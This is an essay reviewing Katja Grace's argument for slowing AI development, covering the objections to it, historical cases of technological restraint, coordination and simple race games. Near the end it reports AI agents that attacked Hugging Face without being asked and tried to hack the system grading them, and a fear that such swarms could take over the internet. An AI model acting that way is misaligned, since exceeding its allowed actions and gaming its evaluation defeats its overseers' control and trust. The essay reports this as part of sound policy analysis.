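# Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI": its arguments and how they have fared

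## What the essay claimed and what it answered

*Let's think about slowing down AI* is an essay by Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of artificial intelligence. She published it on 22 December 2022 and addressed it to people who fear that advanced AI might kill everyone. She argued that these people had spent years trying to make powerful AI safe but had hardly considered the more obvious response of trying to delay or prevent it. In much of the essay, she replies to the reasons people had given her for dismissing that response.

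Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, she explained that the project approaches large questions about AI through smaller ones. To judge whether AI will advance in sudden jumps, for instance, its researchers might ask how fast cotton gins improved and whether Eli Whitney's was much better than earlier ones. She had also surveyed AI researchers about when they expected superhuman AI and looked for weak points in the case that AI could be catastrophic, work she discussed in AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021). She was not an extreme pessimist. The median researcher in her survey put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%, and about half of those who answered were gloomier than she was.

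Grace's readers came mostly from the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and writers who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. In 2022 the community's main hope was alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. Alignment and capabilities researchers were often friends and often had the same employer.

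### The case against slowing

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described this arrangement in an August 2022 post called *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. He asked readers to imagine that Exxon and Greenpeace were the "fossil fuel capabilities" and "fossil fuel safety" sides of one community and went to the same parties. He thought AI already worked like that. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest AI labs, also had two of the biggest safety teams. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. Safety researchers from OpenAI had left to found Anthropic, and most of the $580 million it raised came from people who believed its promise of greater caution.

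Readers kept asking Alexander why people who feared AI did not oppose the labs, as environmentalists oppose oil companies. He offered three reasons. One was the danger of losing a race. A campaign of shaming would do most harm to the companies most capable of shame, and if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, the lead would pass to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety. Using invented dates, he asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. (He granted that a gap of thirty years, in place of four, might change the answer, because alignment could advance so far in the meantime.)

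The next difficulty was worldwide coordination. American regulation might slow all the American labs together, and Alexander could imagine a coalition supporting it, or rules that the largest companies would welcome because they shut out smaller rivals. But American rules do not bind China, and an agreement with China "sounds really hard".

His remaining reason was that the labs were useful allies. They funded safety teams that did good work and gave them access to the latest models. If the safety community opposed the labs, it might lose all this, along with the goodwill of ordinary AI researchers, whom it needed as recruits.

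These reasons make a stronger case together than any of them alone. If safety advocates can influence only the labs that already listen to them, they will slow the most careful developers, leave the others untouched, and give up their own access. On this view, trying to slow AI could leave the world worse off than not trying. Alexander did not hold this view, or not firmly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, from March 2023, he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing: "I'm not against it, I'm just trying to explain the state of the discussion".

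Grace had heard other objections in conversation. Some people thought delay was pointless because everyone would die a few years later anyway, or thought it was impossible to convince enough people of the danger. Others thought that fast progress was safer, that capabilities research prepared people for alignment work, that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules, or that advanced AI would reduce other risks to humanity by more than the risk it added.

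### What Grace meant by slowing down AI

In response, Grace made a fairly modest claim. She argued that the first-pass answer to whether anyone should try to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably", and that people should think a good deal before dismissing so large a range of possible actions. On whether any particular near-term step was a good idea, she "could go either way", and added, "My tentative guess is yes". The "probably" is a starting point for someone who has not yet weighed the objections, whereas she reached her tentative yes after weighing many of them.

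Because the essay's claim is so modest, refuting it requires a difficulty serious enough to show that slowing AI is not worth considering. A reader who accepts the whole essay still does not know which measure to support. Grace was still working on that question in 2023, when she asked on the podcast Hear This Idea whether it was better to delay training new models or releasing them. By then she had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on large AI experiments.

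"Slowing down" covers three things in Grace's usage:

- reducing the speed of AI progress in general, as would happen if funding declined;
- shifting effort from work that leads more directly to dangerous results into other work, as might happen if concern about very large models drove people and money to different projects;
- halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which could mean forever if the systems in question are intrinsically unsafe.

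This broad definition makes "probably" easier to defend, because at least one of so many possible actions may well do some good. It also weakens some of the opposing arguments. For example, Alexander's worry about shaming the most careful labs hardly applies to a funder who quietly moves money from one research programme to another. But the phrase "slowing down AI" can hide large disagreements, because it covers both a person who wants safety tests before each release and a person who wants a permanent ban.

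Grace conceded that people already took parts of this seriously under other names. They discussed "differential progress", which corresponds to shifting effort in her definition. They made plans to coordinate on a slowdown later, such as when a dangerous system was ready for use, and they thought hard about how to avoid speeding AI up. But she found no consideration of actively slowing AI now, and no willingness to aim at that goal under its own name.

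### Whether people were judging the idea fairly

Grace said that her strongest view might be about consistency. She opened the essay with a satirical conversation in which some people, afraid that AI will kill everyone, decide to design a perfectly good, godlike AI to prevent this. When others remark that this sounds ambitious, the first group answers that the matter is very important and that they are extremely smart. They give up a decade and a half later, and the others suggest stopping the dangerous AI from being built. The first group objects that this would involve coordinating numerous people, and they "aren't delusional". Alexander had heard the same argument from people who worked on AI policy. When he told them how hard an agreement with China would be, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded the point.

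The comparison shows that difficulty alone cannot rule out slowing AI, but it does not show that the two tasks are equally difficult. Grace did not claim that they were, only that nobody had good reason to think slowing AI was much harder. There are some reasons to think it might be. A small team could in principle discover how to align an AI, and the discovery would last, whereas a slowdown depends on many people continuing to hold back as the rewards for going ahead grow. A failed campaign against the labs could also lose the access and goodwill that Alexander described, while a failed alignment project mostly wastes its researchers' time. And people with technical training may reasonably expect to be better at technical work than at politics.

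These points are less decisive than they look, because alignment also has a coordination problem. A method for aligning AI helps only if whoever builds the first dangerous system knows of it and chooses to use it. The method must also be ready in time, and slowing AI down is a way to allow more time. Alignment work and efforts to slow AI compete for people and money but otherwise tend to support each other, so it is odd to pursue one enthusiastically and refuse to think about the other.

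Grace also complained of a "can't do attitude". She compared two friends' responses to a suggested trip to the beach. The first friend goes even if there are no towels and no car. The second mentions a package that is due to arrive, then the wind, then a jacket that needs washing, and once these are dealt with, says it will soon be time for dinner. She thought people seemed to respond to the idea of slowing AI as the second friend does. If they had approached technical safety that way, she argued, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

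This is weak as an argument about AI. The reluctant friend may be right that the trip is a bad idea, and a proposal that keeps attracting new objections may have a lot wrong with it. The observation is more useful as a test of whether someone has really considered a question. If they raise a new objection every time an old one is answered, the objections are probably not the reason for their conclusion. Grace reported that people tended to move toward her views while she argued with them, which suggests that at least some of their objections were shallow. But people willing to argue with her for months are not a representative sample.

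Grace's appeal to "robust priors" goes further, since it bears on what the right answer is. She argued that some actions are good on almost any view of the world, while others are good on one highly specific theory and terrible if that theory is wrong. She put slowing the development of dangerous technology in the first group and hastening an arms race between superpowers in the second. In her view, the less thought people have given to a decision, the more they should keep to what is robustly good. Someone who has just thought of taking out a large loan for a fancy car should probably not do it, but someone who has considered it for a month may have grounds to think this is the rare case where it is a good idea. She thought people had adopted the risky and intricate plan on AI at once and then stopped thinking.

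This argument assumes that AI is dangerous. Many people in government think that staying ahead of China in every technology is obviously sound policy, and that it would be rash to act on a theory as specific as extinction through AI. A general presumption against obstructing technological progress could also be called a robust prior, because that progress has done so much good. The argument therefore has little force for anyone who doubts the risk. It should carry some weight with the people Grace was writing for, who did not doubt it, but most of them were not proposing to race. They had chosen to do alignment research and leave the pace of AI to others, and Grace's contrast between slowing and racing does not explain why that is worse than slowing. Some forms of slowing also depend on a specific theory, that developers who obey a restriction will not lose their place to more reckless ones.

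### Why so few people were working on it

Grace suspected that people also had motives they would be less ready to defend than their stated objections. Asking for slower AI means getting in the way of someone else's project, which is uncomfortable. The phrase "slowing down AI" makes people think of industrial sabotage or terrorism, though it could equally mean lobbying the labs to agree on when to pause the release of a model. People who appreciate what technology has done for humanity also dislike siding with the Luddites. Grace replied that wanting good technologies does not require wanting all of them. For someone who expects advanced AI to destroy the world, she argued, leaving it out of a technological utopia is about as Luddite as leaving out radioactive toothpaste. She also noticed that people tend to treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all.

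Hope for utopia can also make people reluctant to slow AI down. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander that takes its title from his comparison, attributes the friendship between safety and capabilities researchers to a shared belief that humanity's long-term goal should be a technological utopia. Grace observed that future generations can wait a little longer for utopia, but people alive now might die just before it arrives. One Astral Codex Ten commenter feared dying of old age between 2060 and 2080 in a cautious world more than being killed by a misaligned AI between 2030 and 2060.

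Grace listed this among the less altruistic motives, which is not quite fair. The same reader pointed out that some 60 million people die every year, mostly from age-related causes, so delaying a technology that might save them could mean more deaths. Whether those deaths outweigh a risk of extinction depends heavily on how much one cares about the future generations that extinction would prevent, and the reader cared about them much less than about people already living. Grace doubted that the choice was so stark, because narrower AI systems might greatly improve medicine and longevity without the same danger, but she acknowledged that others disagreed.

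Grace credited the idea that the subject was under a "quasi-taboo" to lc, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a discussion site that many people in AI safety read. lc's *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like* (2022) took Israel's policy toward Iran's nuclear program as a model. Israel builds missile defenses, but it also works to delay an Iranian weapon and counts every year without one as a gain. lc argued that people who think alignment is nearly hopeless should likewise try to persuade leading AI researchers to stop. lc had tried this on a small scale, arguing online for about an hour with members of EleutherAI, a group that released large language models to the public, and some of them admitted that one of their technical posts had been a bad idea. lc was recommending persuasion, but Israel's methods also include sabotage, so the analogy cannot have helped with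 the association that Grace complained of.

"Taboo" was probably too strong a word. LessWrong readers gave lc's post 678 points, about twice as many as a much-discussed post by Yudkowsky from the same week. When a commenter objected that they had been discussing the idea with people for five years, lc replaced the word with "weird resistance". In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalled that every few weeks somebody had published an essay in favor of slowing AI, without specifics, after which everyone agreed and nothing happened. He and Grace disagree about how much people discussed the idea, but agree that they did little about it. When Alexander asked people in AI policy what the plan was, some told him that somebody else must be working on it, and others that it might be a secret.

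Grace based all of this on her own conversations. She called her evidence "a one-person window" into a large community and acknowledged that things might be different in Washington, or in other conversations in Berkeley. Even if she was right about people's motives, their arguments could still be correct, since someone who hates conflict may be right that a fight with the labs would do harm. Her diagnosis is a reason to re-examine the objections on their merits.

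People in the field, including some inside the labs, now openly discuss slowing down AI. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes only for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He names "capability restraint" as one of the key factors in developing advanced AI safely, alongside safety progress and risk evaluation. Grace had thanked Carlsmith in her essay for discussion or encouragement.

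## Whether AI progress can be slowed

Many people think slowing AI is futile because somebody will build any technology that is possible and useful. Grace linked this idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a "technological completion conjecture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort more or less ceases. Bostrom also described, apparently without accepting it, the cruder view that a policymaker who cuts funding for a dangerous field achieves nothing because somebody else will continue the work. On this view, the more powerful the technology promises to be, the more certain it is that somebody will continue.

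Unlike the cruder view, the conjecture is compatible with what Grace proposed. It would still be true if a technology arrived two centuries late, so a person can accept it and also believe that AI could progress much more slowly.

One of her replies was that nobody builds a machine that is worthless to its owner. For example, nobody has built a machine that sprays excrement in people's eyes, though it would be easy. She argued that if a superintelligent AI would probably destroy the world as soon as someone gave it a task, it is at least as useless, and no deep economic force pulls anyone to make it. She allowed that people might still build it by mistake, or wrongly believe it safe, or accept a distant catastrophe in return for scientific success now.

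These exceptions cover most of what the AI safety community fears. A lab could build a machine that kills its own staff without intending to, because it builds a series of profitable systems, each more capable than the last, and may not know which one will be dangerous. The argument that AI progress can be slowed therefore depends heavily on Grace's other reply, that people often hold back even valuable technologies.

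She listed many that she thought concern about safety or ethics had drastically slowed:

- medical research, including vaccines;
- nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for instance to reduce global warming);
- genetically modified food, gene drives and early work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms;
- nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons;
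- human cloning and the genetic modification of humans;
- new recreational drugs;
- much of the science of human beings, where ethics and privacy rules had, by her estimate, perhaps doubled the work of running a harmless survey.

Grace added that progress can be slow even when nobody is trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

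### Four of the cases

Grace made her list quickly and partly from memory, so some of the entries are worth checking. She wrote that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, despite 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. Strep A is the bacterium that causes strep throat and can lead to rheumatic fever, which damages the heart.

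That account is not quite right. *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023) traces the rule to a trial in Boston in the 1960s. Researchers gave weekly injections of a partly purified vaccine to 21 healthy children whose siblings had had rheumatic fever. Two of the children developed the disease and a third probably did, but the trial had no control group. In 1979 the FDA prohibited strep A organisms and their derivatives in bacterial vaccines. When the FDA withdrew the rule in 2005, it explained in *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* that it had meant to cover only some poorly characterized mixtures then on the market. Its expert panel had expressly declined to condemn purified vaccines, which other researchers were already testing. But developers of new vaccines thought the rule applied to their products too.

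Strep vaccine trials did stop for a long time. Karen Kotloff, who led the first modern trial, told Reuters Health, in *Recombinant Multivalent Group A Strep Vaccine Shows Promise In Phase I Trial*, that no strep vaccine had entered a clinical trial for about 30 years. But her team began recruiting volunteers in Baltimore in 1999, according to Infection Control Today. That was six years before the FDA withdrew the rule, and the FDA itself regulated the trial. Grace was repeating what many scientists believed. *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis*, a research paper, also describes the rule as a ban on studies in humans.

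The rule was probably not the only obstacle. *Group A Streptococcal Infections in Pediatric Age*, a medical review, points to a shortage of money, because the need is greatest in poor countries and a vaccine might not repay its cost. By 2023, well over a decade after the rule was removed, no modern strep A vaccine had got past a small phase 2 trial. The case is therefore good evidence that a misunderstood regulation can hold up research for decades, but weaker evidence that people resist strong economic incentives, since drug companies may not have had one.

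The history of nuclear power is closer to what Grace suggested. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger found that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes in the middle of construction. Apart from two units at one plant, the United States had completed no reactor begun after 1978. Heninger estimated that moving a fifth of the country's electricity from coal to cheaper nuclear power would save $16 billion a year and avoid some 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would bring almost no direct saving.

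Countries differed greatly in how far they restrained nuclear power. Italians voted against it after the Chernobyl disaster, and 94% of voters rejected a revival in 2011. Germany closed its plants after the Fukushima accident. But France got 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and China and India were each building ten or more reactors. Italy and Germany knew how to build reactors and chose not to. Such choices can be reversed. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* attributes the industry's current revival almost entirely to AI companies' demand for electricity.

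Scientists have stopped their own research before, in the case of recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments until scientists had assessed the risks, such as creating gut bacteria that could cause cancer. Everyone complied, including those who disagreed. The following February, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with recommended safety rules. Congress passed no law, but the National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the work, could withhold funding from anyone who ignored the rules. Companies followed them voluntarily.

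The halt on recombinant DNA experiments was an impressive piece of cooperation, but it lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments. The National Library of Medicine judges in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* that it "slowed progress briefly". Grace studied the episode in detail in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), seven years before her essay, and found it unclear whether the scientists could have halted a large part of their field if the danger had looked worse. They wanted to continue their experiments and avoid government regulation, and they tended to think their own experiments safer than other people's. The feared dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so nobody learned how well the arrangement would have handled a real danger.

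Human cloning and gene editing are the closest precedents for what Grace hoped for with AI. She observed that countries barely pursue them, even though they have made no explicit agreement and might gain a competitive advantage. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But Grace did not examine the case further, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the genetic engineering of humans among "plausible" examples that its researchers have not investigated. Any advantage to a country would take a generation to appear, so it is easier to forgo than the profit from a product that sells next year. The scientist also broke the norm despite the restraint of others, which the world could tolerate because a few edited babies do not endanger everyone else.

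### How far the cases apply to AI

AI Impacts later studied such restraint more systematically. Besides nuclear power, Heninger investigated geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from all three. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of that amount in costs, yet climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for covid until several vaccines already had approval. In all three cases, social norms did much to hold the technology back, especially where they backed up enforceable rules, as with nuclear safety regulations, which an executive could not defy without ending their career.

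These are counterexamples to the claim that no one can hold back a valuable technology, but they do not show how often people succeed in doing so. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for cases in which someone resisted, so it has no list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Its researchers had investigated three cases and listed eleven more as plausible. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* looks for other times when scientists called a moratorium on their own research while they met to discuss it, and counts at least two in all, with several doubtful contenders.

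It is also hard to tell who was tempted to pursue these technologies. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits the public rather than the utility, and a drug company would not have earned much more by ending the pandemic two months sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects the profits from AI to be easier to capture. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly argues that politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, whereas a reactor takes far longer.

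Several of the cases concern the use of a technology more than research into it, but stopping use can slow research too. Nuclear power, for example, was getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970, when builders lost the chance to learn by building. AI may be different, because a lab can make a model much more capable before it releases anything and can use the model for its own research. A limit on releases might therefore leave the most dangerous work unaffected.

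AI Impacts saw two further difficulties. First, the taboo on geoengineering took hold while the field was small, whereas AI already had a large literature and many people with careers in it. Even the geoengineering taboo was fragile. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke it, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Second, two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world, so a level of restraint that counts as a great success for nuclear power could be a failure for AI. This is a serious objection to relying on norms to prevent dangerous AI forever, but a much weaker one to using them to gain time. If powerful AI needs huge facilities and easily tracked equipment, it will also be easier to control than geoengineering research, and more like nuclear power.

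### Coordination without a world government

Grace thought that people who call a slowdown impossible usually imagine a treaty that binds every country and that every country has a reason to break. She pointed out that large numbers of people often behave alike without a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because people know it is not in their interest. Stigma deters people from bestiality, including some who see nothing wrong with it. Even people who think Victorian dress more beautiful than modern clothes don't wear it in the street, because it is not done. Norms about acceptable speech can spread from a small group of believers if people also fear punishment for failing to punish others.

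Grace argued that if AI is dangerous enough, people would avoid building it for the same reason they avoid eating sand, so good information about the danger may be all the coordination they need. If information is not enough, widespread disapproval of AI research could discourage even people who do not share the concern. Governments might also independently pass similar laws restricting AI, since none of them wants to lose power to machines.

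The sand comparison works only when the harm is plain to each person who might cause it. Eating sand is unpleasant from the first mouthful, but AI systems have been useful for years, and people disagree about when that will change. As Grace noted, countries with very different cultures adopted similar laws on cloning, but France and Italy, two neighbors with much in common, took opposite approaches to nuclear power. Laws that differ between countries may still slow AI progress considerably if they apply where the leading developers work, though developers elsewhere might then overtake them.

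Many of the actions Grace suggested were ordinary. People could decline to work on advancing AI or to invest in it, and try to persuade others to do the same. They could negotiate with labs or criticize them in public, demonstrate the danger convincingly, or write science fiction about it. Researchers could agree on precautions for specified situations, as at Asilomar, and funders could move money from making models larger to understanding them. Governments could restrict the supply of computer chips. Labs could publish less of what helps their rivals, and journals could register who made a discovery first while keeping the details secret. Physicists had done something like this in the 1940s to avoid helping the German nuclear program.

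### Whether careless rules would help

Grace argued that regulators who know little about advanced AI could still slow it, even though they might write the wrong rules, because "obstruction doesn't need discernment". A government has to understand something to speed it up, but rules written in ignorance slow things down every day, usually by accident. The public did not need to understand genetic engineering to hold it back. She tentatively expected that even poorly aimed efforts to slow things around AI would slow AI on the whole.

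The strep A rule is stronger evidence for Grace's argument than she knew, because the FDA was targeting crude mixtures of bacteria but helped to freeze work on a whole class of vaccines. The rule also shows the harm that careless obstruction can do, since that class included safer, purified vaccines. *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape*, a scientific review, reports that the purified vaccines had protected up to 89% of volunteers in studies in the 1970s, without serious side effects. Nuclear regulation did similar damage when utilities burned coal instead, which kills far more people than nuclear power does.

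A badly designed AI rule could likewise burden the people who study how models go wrong, or block medical uses of AI, while a lab continued its riskiest research in private. This would slow progress in some sense without making the world safer. Grace's claim holds if the aim is only to slow a broad field, but to gain time to make AI safe, a rule has to slow capabilities research more than it slows safety work. Designing such a rule takes some discernment, though perhaps not much. A limit on the computing power used for the largest models would be crude, but it would mainly affect the developers who build them.

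### Whether the public is easy to convince

Grace expected most people to readily accept that AI is dangerous, though her evidence was thin. She had discussed the subject easily with strangers, including a makeup artist who gave her a long rant about advanced AI and a driver in Santiago who had a book on the future of humanity open on the front seat. American surveys suggested "substantial though not overwhelming" concern. In a British survey, only two of eight visions of AI's future excited people more than they worried them. She also cited the 5–10% estimate of the chance of extinction from her survey of researchers. She guessed that the skeptics who couldn't be persuaded were mostly intellectuals who spent their time near the AI safety community, especially on Twitter.

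Grace was largely right about public opinion. Repeated polls have since found more Americans worried about AI than excited by it. But the polls don't show that arguments like hers persuaded anyone, and some people who want slower progress are thinking of jobs or children. The worry people report in polls also may not much affect how they vote. Many of the researchers Grace cited kept working on AI even though, by their own estimates, it had a substantial chance of causing extinction. Grace noticed this gap between belief and action, and thought that people who were already convinced would be easy to organize.

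In a speech in early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress to halt the development of advanced AI temporarily and to ban superintelligence permanently. Millonte (2026) reports in *Why does Bernie Sanders call for a pause on AI development?* that he called AI a "national emergency" and warned that millions of Americans could lose their jobs. He also spoke of privacy, children's well-being and the stability of democratic institutions. His proposal goes further than most of Grace's suggestions, and it fits her view that people can support the same restraint for different reasons. So far it is a request to Congress and has not slowed AI development.

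### Whether ten lab leaders would be enough

Grace also guessed that it might not be necessary to convince everyone. She thought there would be a decent slowdown if the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs came to see the danger as "a massive deal, worth prioritizing", though she said she had little evidence for this.

In September 2026 one of those leaders, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, publicly asked for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked, and had tried to hack the system that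 was grading them. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

By "pacing" Amodei meant slowing the gains in capability without stopping development. Developers would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives a team from outside, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that it can check safety practices and report incidents.
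- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, letting evaluators in, regardless of what others did. This makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow progress. The other two steps do limit progress, but Anthropic cannot take them alone.

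Other leaders responded warmly. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman told staff at OpenAI that the company was considering slowing down. The week before, it had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, but a delayed release is weak evidence about the pace of research on the next model.

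None of this shows that progress slowed, and by Amodei's account it had been speeding up. Grace's guess looks too optimistic so far, though it may be too early to judge. Only three leaders, rather than ten, had endorsed or considered slowing down, and a leader can say that Amodei is right without making the danger a priority. Amodei had long thought AI dangerous. He writes that he and his colleagues have weighed its risks against its benefits since they founded Anthropic, and for years they responded by trying to build it more carefully than others would. He now wants a slowdown in which developers lose no commercial advantage and the United States keeps its lead, which no lab leader can arrange without the cooperation of rivals and governments.

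## Whether competition forces developers to race

Alexander's warning about losing a race applies even to a developer that would rather not race. If careful developers slow down while others carry on, they lose their influence over how safe the first very powerful system is and whose purposes it serves. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* applies similar reasoning to countries. It argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape its rules, and that they should not squander their large advantage in computing power.

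Grace told her friends that nobody has a reason to race if the prize is death. They answered that death was not certain, and that the other side was going to build powerful AI anyway and might use it to put worse values in permanent control of the future. Even if racing would probably kill everyone, they thought, so much was at stake in the few good outcomes that it mattered who won.

### Three games

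Grace replied by asking what game the developers are playing. In each of her simple models, two players choose whether to build powerful AI or pass. Building uses 1 unit, and each player has 10 units to lose. The table lists Player 1's payoff first. If only Player 2 builds, the payoffs swap.

| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race (50% chance of doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
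| Only Player 1 builds | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Building gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does: 9 instead of 0 if the other doesn't build, and −1 instead of −10 if the other does. So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

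In the suicide race, everyone loses everything if anyone builds. A player who expects the other to build loses 10 by not building and 11 by building, so they have no reason to build even if their rival is certain to. Grace thought this model was right for anyone who believes misaligned AI means near-certain death.

In the safety-or-suicide race, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the payoffs are those of the arms race. Each player now does best by copying the other. The game therefore has two equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. Either both players build or neither does, and both prefer the equilibrium in which neither builds.

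### How much trust restraint needs

Grace noted that the last game turns into the arms race if the chance of doom is very low and into the suicide race if it is very high. She did not calculate the thresholds, but they follow from her payoffs. If the chance of doom is *p*, a player who builds alone gets 9 − 20*p*, and each player gets −1 − 10*p* if both build. A player who passes while the other builds gets −10 regardless of *p*. Building is therefore better whatever the other player does if *p* is below 0.45, and passing is better whatever the other player does if *p* is above 0.9. Between those values, each player should do what the other does.

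If a player is unsure what the other will do, passing is better in the middle range only if the chance that the other builds is below 2 − 0.9/*p*.

| Chance of doom | Payoff for building alone | Payoff if both build | When passing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | −3 | Never |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | If the chance that the rival builds is below 20% |
| 60% | −3 | −7 | If it is below 50% |
| 75% | −6 | −8.5 | If it is below 80% |
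| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | Always |

Grace's model supports her claim that a race is not inevitable, but whether a player should hold back depends heavily on how much they trust the other player. At a 50% chance of doom, a player should hold back only if they are more than 80% sure the other will too.

Most of the researchers in Grace's survey were less pessimistic than that. Their median estimate of the chance of doom was 5–10%, and with Grace's payoffs, a player who shared it should always build. But in these payoffs extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival, and Grace acknowledged that she had made the numbers up. If extinction means losing 100 units instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of doom exceeds about 8%, and at a 50% chance of doom, passing is better unless the rival is more than 92% likely to build.

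If a rival will certainly build, counting extinction as a greater loss does not by itself change the best response. The player should still build unless the chance of doom is above 90%, because the rival creates the danger anyway. This result assumes that a second builder adds nothing to the danger. If joining the race instead raises the chance of doom from 40% to 50%, because both sides hurry, and extinction counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 46 from passing and 51 from building. It is then better to stay out even if the rival races.

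### How bad a rival's victory would be

Grace's friends had also argued that a rival would make worse use of success, which the simple games leave out. She modeled this in a spreadsheet. Two players, Alice and Bob, each divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and one of them is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work. The more effort Alice puts into capabilities relative to Bob, the more likely she is to be first. Each player's safety is their own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The value of the outcome depends on who wins and whether the AI is aligned. In a second version, the players choose how fast to go, and the amount of alignment work is fixed.

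Grace then described a situation in which she thought most people would expect Alice to race:

- Unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing extinction and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- Bob puts everything into capabilities. If Alice does the same, each has a 50% chance of being first. If she puts everything into safety, Bob will certainly be first.
- Half of Alice's safety work carries over to Bob.
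- Bob is a little less wise than Alice. Even with aligned AGI, he has a 5% chance of producing a mediocre, somewhat bad future, whereas Alice always gets the best one.

According to the spreadsheet, Alice should put everything into safety. A simplified reconstruction shows why. Utopia counts as 1 and extinction as 0, and unaligned AGI is assumed to lead to extinction in 14% of cases and utopia in the other 86%. If both players race, the result is worth about 0.86 whoever wins. If Alice works only on safety, Bob wins, but his AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned. His victory is worth about 0.95 if his AGI is aligned and about 0.86 if it isn't, for an average of about 0.91.

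Grace assumed Bob's victory is nearly as good as Alice's, so Alice gives up very little by letting him win. If his victory is worth less than about 91% of what Grace assumed, Alice should race. Someone who thinks an authoritarian government would use AGI to make its rule permanent would discount that rival's victory by far more than 9%.

The more dangerous AI is, however, the larger that discount has to be. If unaligned AGI has a 50% chance of causing extinction instead of 7%, with the rest of the example unchanged, Alice should race only if Bob's victory is worth less than about 46% of what Grace assumed. People who agree about how a race works can still disagree about whether to race, because they differ about how likely AI is to kill everyone and how much worse the world would be if the other side won. Unlike her friends, Grace doubted that foreign values were much worse than local ones,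 since any humans with vast intelligence to help them might create a similar utopia.

### Who "we" are

In all these models, one player decides what to do about another. Grace thought people took too narrow a view of whose choice they were discussing. When they said "we" would lose if "we" slowed down, they usually used "we" to mean the AI safety community, the United States, or themselves and their readers. Other people might have good options even if those groups have none.

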